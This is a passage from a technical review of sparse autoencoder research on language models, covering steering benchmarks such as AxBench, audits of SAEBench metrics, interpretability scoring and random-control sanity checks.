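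GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (c), whether it related to the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any rating is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a later reply to AxBench, gives examples. With a "China" latent turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by recommending the Forbidden City. The judge gave the answer 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a reminder to drink responsibly. This response got 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for instruction, so it scored 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

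This rule is harsh because a model that ignores the steering completely can still get full marks for instruction and fluency, and an ordinary average would then give it 1.33.

### What AxBench found

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with several alternatives. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small add-on matrices, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction for each concept from the labelled examples. Difference-in-means also produces one direction, by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

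| Method | Steering, average of four layers | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 | Detection, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
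| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but the team could afford to run it only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

The SAE's average steering score is very low, at 0.165. A response scores at least 1 unless one of its ratings is zero, so at least five in six responses had a zero rating. Difference-in-means was not much better, beating the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and in only 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. The direction from a linear probe steered worse than the SAE. AxBench is therefore strong evidence that prompting and fine-tuning steer better than SAEs, but much weaker evidence that any simple direction steers better than an SAE latent.

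Detection and steering also came apart. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many Neuronpedia labels were poor. Steering did not improve at all. (Detection was an easy task in one respect, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.)

Wu and colleagues accept that the labels explain at least part of the SAE's poor performance. A wrong label hurts the SAE more than it hurts prompting or fine-tuning, which use the label itself or examples of it and don't depend on what the latent does. Wu and colleagues also steered by adding the latent's direction, whereas Anthropic had clamped the latent. Clamping with the error term restored did worse, averaging about 0.09, so the choice of edit doesn't explain the low score.

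### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. A label usually describes the text that activates a latent, which may have little to do with the latent's effect on the output. They therefore distinguished input latents, which detect a pattern in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce certain words.

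To tell them apart, they multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into scores for the next token. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent should promote. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the latent up strongly. They then took the token from the list that ranked highest in the model's predictions and computed

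(1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is the amount by which the edit raises this quantity. Because V is very large, a token near the top of the ranking contributes almost exactly its probability.

One latent at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Some latents score well on both measures but still steer oddly. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write repeatedly about lenses.

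Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. When they kept only latents with output scores above 0.9, the average number of listed tokens in a steered text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a latent promotes those tokens.

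Arad and colleagues' AxBench results are more independent, since a judge rates the responses against Neuronpedia's labels. On Gemma 2 9B, latents with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140, and Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold. But Arad and colleagues' own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

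The rest of the improvement came from differences in the evaluation. Arad and colleagues drew different instructions, matched to the concept's genre, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They mention the instructions and the instability of language-model judges as possible reasons for the higher scores. They also averaged in a different order, which can raise the score but not lower it. Suppose two responses get the top rating of 2 on everything, except that one gets 0 for concept and the other gets 0 for instruction. Under AxBench's rule, both score 0. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the responses, which gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and then take the harmonic mean, which is 1.2.

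They did not rerun the competing methods under these conditions, so their claim that filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401, compares scores from two different evaluations. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the competitors' scores cover all 500 concepts. Filtering clearly helps at layer 20, and the distinction between input and output latents explains why the best detectors in AxBench were no better at steering, but the evidence for parity with supervised methods is much weaker.

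### New labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They looked for the latents whose predictions best matched each tag.

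They measured how well a latent matched a tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is and penalises false alarms heavily. At their setting, a false alarm for a tag on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. For each pair, they clamped the latent at strengths from 100 to 575 while Gemma 2 9B answered 20 instructions. They chose the strength by cross-validation and scored it on separate responses. They tuned the method on layer 32 and held out layer 17 as a check.

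Steering with labels from several of the forums scored close to the LoRA result that Wu and colleagues reported, though still below prompting. The results appear only as plots, so the gap is hard to state exactly. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents under their original Neuronpedia labels and got scores similar to AxBench's. This supports the original measurement and suggests that the improvement came from the choice of latents and labels.

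Some of that improvement probably came from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but they used its old score on the old concepts. On the concept rating alone, steering nearly caught up with prompting, so easier labels can't be the whole explanation. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so picking good latents helped even without relabelling.

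Jørgensen and Hansen think that the judge was sometimes too strict. A "cavalry" latent made Gemma write about a horse in an exercise about a chicken, and a "Spain" latent made it write code comments in Spanish. The judge gave both responses 0 for concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

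Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal addresses a different question from AxBench. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts and then measured how well each method produced them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a large set of latents and tags and kept only the best-matching pairs. Their results show that some latents steer well and can be found using labelled data, but not that a concept chosen in advance will have a usable latent. The closest test of that is the AxBench run that used labelled data to pick a latent for each fixed concept, and it scored 0.157.

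The reliance on labelled data also removes one of the main attractions of SAEs, that they need no labels. Anyone with enough tagged posts could compute a difference-in-means direction from them, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not test one on their tags. Tuning the strength for each latent adds work and is not an advantage over AxBench. The AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for every concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents. Their method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another collection of SAEs.

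### Language control and groups of latents

CLaS-Bench, which Gurgurov and colleagues published in 2026, comes closer to a direct test of what the SAE adds. It scores methods on whether they make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language and whether the answer is relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference-in-means scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. Both methods used the same nominal strength, but they had different layers to choose from, and the best settings were at layer 20 for raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE. The raw-activation method worked much better as a whole, but the comparison doesn't establish that the SAE caused the gap.

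Most of these tests amplified one latent at a time, but later work in 2026 looked at groups. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, for every selection method it tested, performance eventually levelled off or fell as the group grew. It also describes an experiment that kept the top half of a group and replaced the rest with latents drawn at random from nearby ranks. With a group of 20, for example, the top 10 stay and the other 10 come from ranks 10 to 30. Some of these mixed groups steered better than the original 20. With enough draws, a few might do so by luck, but the result does suggest that the usual rankings are a poor guide to which latents steer well.

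Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chose the group as a whole. The method records how often each latent fires in a target dataset and in a starting dataset, and measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here p and q are the two firing rates, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. A latent that fires 10% of the time in one dataset and 50% in the other contributes about 0.15 bits, while a latent with equal rates contributes nothing. The method adds latents one by one to reduce the total, and excludes any that would push the model too far from ordinary text.

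Morise tested the method by asking models for a question about a given topic and steering them towards one of seven kinds of question, such as those about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, the method beat an explicit instruction for five of the seven kinds. SAE steering rarely beats a prompt, and here it needed at least 10,000 generated examples of each kind. The steering figures are also the best from a range of strengths, so steering had more attempts than the prompt. As in the earlier studies, fluency fell when the steering was too strong.

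### What a successful edit explains

Turning up a latent adds its direction to the model's activations at one layer. If the model then writes about horses, the investigator has learned that this addition can cause such output. Jørgensen and Hansen treat such a result as confirmation of the latent's true label. The result is good evidence for a label that describes the latent's effect on the output, but weaker evidence about the unedited model. Clamping sets the latent to a large value even on tokens where it would normally be inactive, which may produce the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use.

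The latents that steer best may explain the least about why a model produced its output. Arad and colleagues found output latents mostly in the last third of the model, close to where it selects its next word. If the "hair" latent is active during an ordinary response, that suggests the model is about to write "hair", but not why. The "primary" latent is nearly useless for steering, but its label may accurately describe something the model detected in the text. Failure to steer is therefore weak evidence against a label that describes a latent's input.

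To explain a response produced without steering, an investigator could start with two closely matched prompts, only one of which leads the model to mention horses. If the latent is active only on that prompt, the investigator can lower it to its value on the other and see whether the mention of horses disappears while the rest of the answer stays the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using such naturally occurring values, making edits of equal size in other directions, and checking for side effects. These checks would still not test the pathway from the latent to the answer.

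## SAEBench and whether its scores can be trusted

No one has a list of a language model's true features, so people who design SAEs compare them by indirect measures. Usually they count an SAE as better if it reconstructs activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. It became the standard way to show that a new design is an improvement. In May 2026 Chanin, one of its contributors, published an audit of it, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Chanin advised researchers to stop using two of the measures and found the others noisier than most people had assumed.

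### What the metrics measure

**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents capture a concept people already have, such as a profession or the language of a document. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, the benchmark ranks latents by the same difference in averages that Kantamneni and colleagues used, but fits its probe to only the top one, two or five. The score is the probe's accuracy on new examples.

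**Automated interpretability** measures how well people could label the latents. In SAEBench's version, GPT-4o-mini labels 1,000 randomly chosen latents and then predicts which of 14 passages activate each one. Four of the passages are chosen because they activate the latent, and the other ten are random. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

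**RAVEL** measures whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, the benchmark copies a learned selection of latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". Ideally, the model then gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as the language spoken there. The main score, disentanglement, averages success at changing the chosen attribute and success at preserving the others.

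**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so it learns gender along with profession. The benchmark ablates the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on data with all four combinations:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

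If ablation raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, the score is 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29.

**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** uses a probe for each of several classes, such as five professions. The benchmark ablates the latents most important to one probe, then subtracts the other probes' average loss in accuracy from that probe's loss. If the accountant probe loses 0.30 in accuracy and the others lose 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25.

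SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the benchmark ablates. "TPP top-50" means the TPP score with 50 latents ablated. Karvonen and colleagues mainly present results for 20 latents, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

The other three metrics measure reconstruction, the removal of dangerous biological knowledge, and absorption, a fault in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover and specialised latents activate instead.

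### Better reconstruction without better scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using the same data in the same order. When fewer than 100 latents were active on an average token, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth. But over the usual range of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Similarly, Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs trained with p-annealing, but did worse on absorption.

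Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability scores. They lowered SCR scores for most designs but generally raised them for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits a concept among more specialised latents, so ablating 20 of them removes less of the concept. The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE may keep the general version of the concept intact. The fall in SCR persisted when the team ablated more latents, which suggests that it did not occur simply because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

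The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active per token on average, and the SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think a model of that size represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the metric to work. They also warn that the eight scores cannot be meaningfully combined into one, and that other methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

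### Measuring the same SAE five times

Chanin first ran the evaluations five times on one SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed, so any change in the score was noise. He reports this noise as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which was 0.2% for sae-probes (a later version of sparse probing built on Kantamneni's 113 datasets) and 23% for TPP top-50. The TPP figure is high partly because the mean score was only 0.094, which makes a standard deviation of 0.021 proportionally large.

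Chanin also calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

s is the standard deviation over the five runs, and the factor 2.78 accounts for estimating s from only five runs. For sparse probing with a single latent, s was about 0.009 and the minimum is 0.035. Suppose a researcher runs this test once on an old design and once on a new one, and gets 0.72 and 0.74. The gain of 0.02 is below the minimum, so the researcher can't tell from it which SAE is better.

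The minimum also depends on the SAE. Applying the formula to the other three SAEs that Chanin measured gives about 0.012, 0.016 and 0.024, so a gain of 0.02 would count on two of them. Repetition helps as well. With five runs of each SAE, his formula lowers the 0.035 to about 0.013. (He prints a smaller multiplier for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

A metric can give consistent scores and still miss something important. In another check, Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability hardly changed, because these metrics only use information about when latents fire. RAVEL's disentanglement score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

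### Scores during training

To test whether scores improve as an SAE learns, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved. SCR and TPP at top-500 fell, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. SCR top-10 also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, so the problem is not confined to large ablations.

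Chanin takes such a fall as a sign that the metric measures something other than quality. That is plausible but not certain, because training improves reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs with better reconstruction can be worse at isolating concepts. The score could therefore be falling because the SAE has become worse at isolating concepts.

He then tried a harder comparison, closer to the choices SAE designers face. He trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used, with three training runs per version. For each of 34 scores, he calculated what share of the variation came from the version rather than from the training seed or the moment of measurement. Pure noise would produce a share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven scores exceeded that threshold. Four of them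 describe the SAE's reconstruction or how many latents ever fire. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentanglement.

On nine scores, a different version came out best in each of the three training runs, whereas picking winners at random would give about 13 such scores. The benchmark may not be at fault, since the four versions may be about equally good on most of these measures. A designer would still learn little from it about which version to use.

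### Checking against known answers

Chanin's last test used SynthSAEBench, which he created with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each with a known direction. Many features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and some features are active much more often than others. Each activation is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a fixed offset. The investigator knows which features produced each activation, while the SAE is given only the activations.

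Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this data, each with 4,096 latents. To score how well they recovered the known features, he paired each SAE direction with a different known direction and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, where 1 means a perfect match. He then recreated sparse probing, SCR and TPP for the artificial features and calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the recovery scores. A correlation of 1 means that both rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite orders. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he could not test them this way.

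| Metric | Noise between repeated runs | Change during training | Rank correlation with recovery of known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 1.2% | Rises | 0.70 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Rises | Not testable |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.2% | Rises | Not testable |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | Falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | Falls | −0.64 |
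| TPP top-10 | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP top-500 | 2.8% | Falls | 0.60 |

The sparse probing figure is for tasks of predicting whether a single feature is active, with the feature chosen from the common ones that an SAE of this size should learn. With 16 latents, the metric could not separate good SAEs from better ones, because almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on these tasks even though average cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

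SCR top-10 has a respectable correlation of 0.65, but it scored a perfect SAE, built from the known features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On three variations of the artificial data, its correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though these figures are rough because Chanin trained only five SAEs on each variation. TPP top-500 has a decent correlation on the features the SAE should have learned, but a higher one, 0.71, on features the SAE was too small to learn, so it probably measures something other than recovery.

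Relying on these correlations means assuming that real activations resemble the artificial ones. SynthSAEBench constructs its activations as sums of a few fixed directions, in line with the theory behind SAEs. If language models store information differently, a metric could pass this test and still be a poor measure of what a real SAE has learned.

### Which latents should count most

Automated interpretability did fairly well in Chanin's audit, but researchers at Google DeepMind had already found a weakness in the way it averages. The usual score gives every latent equal weight, however often it fires. When an investigator looks at an ordinary piece of text, though, the latents that fire often are the ones that keep appearing. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average weighted by frequency:

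weighted score = Σ fᵢ sᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where fᵢ is how often latent i fires and sᵢ is its interpretability score.

They support this with a constructed SAE that scores well but explains almost nothing. Most of its latents are easy to label because each detects one specific pair of adjacent words. A much smaller group, with one latent for each dimension of the activation, does nearly all the reconstruction, and people can't interpret these latents. If 99,000 word-pair latents score 0.9 and 1,000 others score 0, the ordinary average is 0.89. But if one word-pair latent and all 1,000 of the others fire on each token, the weighted average is 0.9/1,001, or less than 0.001.

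Across several designs of real SAEs, the ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that interpretability usually fell as more latents were active and that latents which fired more often tended to be less interpretable. When the team trained JumpReLU SAEs with an extra penalty on frequent latents, their weighted scores tended to be higher than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs. The team did not conclude that the change was an improvement, because some frequent latents might represent something real that nobody had yet interpreted.

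*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, October 2026) made a similar argument using the strength of a latent as well as its frequency. It defines a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation of all latents. If one latent has a value of 8 and the others add up to 2, its dominance is 0.8. In SAEs with thousands of latents, a few can supply a disproportionate share of the activation. In the median SAE the ten most frequent latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on a given input, and in some SAEs more than 30%.

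Zhang and Wang report that the most dominant latents are less interpretable than the rest and more often have near-duplicates elsewhere in the dictionary. They call this hidden polysemanticity, because average interpretability across all latents can be high even when the dominant ones respond to unrelated things. Their alternative score, DAME, takes dominance into account. They also found that sparser SAEs tended to have more dominant latents. Forcing an SAE to use fewer latents may therefore concentrate activity in a few that mix concepts instead of separating those concepts.

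Dominance only measures a latent's share of the SAE's code. A latent can take a large value and still have little effect on what the model writes, so these results don't show that the muddled latents matter most to the model's behaviour.

### Scoring a label without reading it

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026), another October paper, questions the test items used in automated interpretability. It studies fuzzing, a version of the test in which a language model receives a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the latent's label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests. For 500 random latents from GPT-2 small, it had usually cut each activating passage so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle, the ninth of 17. The ninth token was nearly always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others.

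A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, with activating and non-activating passages weighted equally. The language models that had read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code and had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random, the rule would get 88.0% and would no longer clearly beat the language models. But a rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, gets 96.9%.

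These results show that a judge can pass the test without understanding the label, but they don't show that language models do so. Chen found 16 items for each of the main judges in which the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, and the judges rarely chose that answer. In a separate experiment, Chen asked one model to predict activation token by token. On passages cut at random points, its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it saw the real labels, and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among latents. The model was therefore using the labels. Its scores were mostly higher on the centred passages, but Chen did not find that centring changed the ranking of the latents.

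SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so a rule that relies on marks cannot work there. Chen recommends reporting a test's score next to the best score that a rule can achieve on the same items without reading the label, and this general advice still applies to other tests of labels.

### Claims that one design beats another

Progress on SAE designs comes mostly from small changes, which papers justify with small gains on metrics like those in SAEBench. After Chanin's audit, a gain on SCR or TPP alone is poor evidence that a new design is better. A small gain on another metric needs repeated evaluations and several trained copies of each design, because rerunning the evaluation on one copy doesn't measure the variation between training runs. The audit shows that many comparisons were too weak to establish which design was better, but it doesn't show that any particular design is worse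 than its inventors claimed.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is somewhat weaker, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. Their lead on SCR is unlikely to be measurement noise, because Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption, whereas SCR top-20 varied by about 3% between repeated runs. But SCR may not measure quality at all. The results on RAVEL and sparse probing are more reliable. Chanin did not audit absorption, because it diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring quality in general.

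Large differences between designs are also easier to trust than small ones. When Chanin compared the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the metrics ranked them in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the four similar Matryoshka versions, the average was 0.08, close to no agreement.

The audit does not undermine the comparisons between SAEs and other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues measured accuracy on the classification tasks themselves, and their large collection of datasets is one reason that sae-probes was the most reliable metric Chanin tested. He suggests improving the other metrics in the same way, by using more varied datasets and training their probes more carefully.

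## Tests against random baselines

Chanin mostly compared SAEs with one another. A null test instead measures how high an SAE can score without having learned the model's features. Researchers build a control SAE that had no chance to learn those features and give it the same test. If the control scores well, a high score does not show that an SAE has learned the features, although the real SAE may still have learned them.

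The argument is weaker if the control can still learn part of what the score measures, because the control may then score well for that reason. Two groups have run tests with random controls. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made parts of the SAE itself random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights.

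### Artificial data with 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial data, where they could check recovery directly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of the active ones:

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is its strength, which is usually close to 1. About 20 features are active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data. Earlier tests on artificial data had typically used dictionaries about twice as large as the number of dimensions. This dictionary was 32 times the number of dimensions, which is closer to practice. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of at least one latent.

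In the uniform setting, where every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. A Matryoshka SAE recovered one. The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered three, even though they explained about 67% of the variance.

The long-tailed setting is more like real text. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9% while explaining about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common.

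The 71% is less surprising if the 297 features that BatchTopK recovered were the most common ones. They would then account for nearly 60% of all the activity in the data, and an SAE could explain much of the variance with them alone. In the uniform setting, each feature contributes equally, so an SAE that explains two thirds of the variance with three recovered features must be using directions that are not the true ones. The uniform result is therefore better evidence that good reconstruction doesn't imply recovery.

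TopK's success shows that the uniform data contained enough information to recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's simpler rule is more stable in this setting. They doubt that its success carries over to real activations, because partly frozen TopK SAEs score about as well as a fully trained one on Gemma 2 2B. But they also argue that these scores don't indicate whether an SAE has recovered features, so the comparison can't show that the trained TopK SAE failed to recover them.

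TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, the more structured artificial data that Chanin used. Its average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, while the other designs ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. The failure in the uniform setting therefore seems specific to particular designs and training settings. It is unclear why TopK and BatchTopK perform so differently, since they differ only in how they divide the same total number of active latents among samples.

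### Freezing half of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues could not check feature recovery directly on a real model, so they used controls. Each control restricts either the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, or the decoder, which determines the direction it adds.

In the frozen-decoder SAE, every latent keeps its initial random decoder direction, and training changes only the encoder. In the soft-frozen version, training can also change the decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, and training changes only the threshold at which each latent fires and its decoder direction.

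The team trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They started all of them from the same random values and showed them the data in the same order. These are the results for BatchTopK, with 160 latents active on an average token:

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
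|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing score is RAVEL disentanglement. In this version of the interpretability test, half of the passages activate the latent, so random guessing scores 0.5. A dash marks results that the paper reports as a distribution instead of an average.

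The abstract compares the trained SAE with whichever control scored best on each measure. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.88 in the body of the paper), against 0.90 for the trained SAE, and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing with one latent, against 0.72. No single control matches the trained SAE on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on probing, and the frozen decoder only 0.55 on editing.

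Even the frozen decoder contains some information about the model. Its reported scores come from random directions drawn with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions favour the parts of the space that the model uses most. With directions drawn evenly from the whole space, its probing score was 0.669.

The gap of 0.029 on one-latent probing could be noise, since it is smaller than the largest of Chanin's minimum reliable differences for this metric. With five latents, the trained SAE did better. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and on Llama 3 8B, using both BatchTopK and JumpReLU on each. The trained SAE beat the best control on five-latent probing in all six comparisons, by 0.026 to 0.071. They suggest that the controls are worse at providing several latents that complement one another.

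### How much the controls could still learn

Chanin's shuffling test showed that interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire and hardly at all on their directions. Both versions of the frozen decoder leave the encoder free to learn, so neither is much of a null test for these two measures. In one example that Korznikov and colleagues give from a soft-frozen SAE, a latent with a nearly random direction learned to fire on words about kindness. Its label accurately describes behaviour that the latent learned in training.

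The frozen encoder is the more suitable control here, and the trained SAE is much more interpretable. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90. But the frozen encoder scored 0.638 on one-latent probing, where guessing gives 0.5. Its margin over chance was about three fifths of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this score to the size of the dictionary, since some of its more than 70,000 random latents will match a concept by luck.

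The soft-frozen decoder needs a closer look, because it did best on two of the three headline measures and because "cosine similarity of at least 0.8" sounds more restrictive than it is. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction w, at right angles to a feature f. It may move to

d = 0.8 w + 0.6 f

which has a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with w and 0.6 with f. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions. In a space that large, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. The permitted movement is therefore enough for a latent to carry a good deal of information about any feature.

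A single latent in this position can explain 36% of the variation that the feature contributes. If ten latents start from different random directions and all tilt towards f in the same way, together they can explain about 85%, because the part they share adds up faster than their random parts. So a soft-frozen SAE can represent a feature by spreading it over several latents, but no single latent can point in the feature's direction.

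Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that at least one latent could exactly match a randomly chosen feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This bound does not apply to partial matches, which are enough to explain a good score.

In the paper's own results, when the frozen and soft-frozen decoders both start from directions drawn evenly from the whole space, the frozen one explains 43% of the variance and scores 0.562 on editing, while the soft-frozen one explains 79% and scores 0.728. The two controls differ only in whether the directions can move. Almost all of the soft-frozen decoder's advantage comes from these adjustments, although Korznikov and colleagues describe them as vanishingly small.

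Still, high scores on editing and interpretability don't establish that each latent points along one of the model's features, though many researchers treat a latent's direction as the feature itself. The soft-frozen SAE could have learned such directions only by extraordinary luck, yet it matched the trained SAE on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability.

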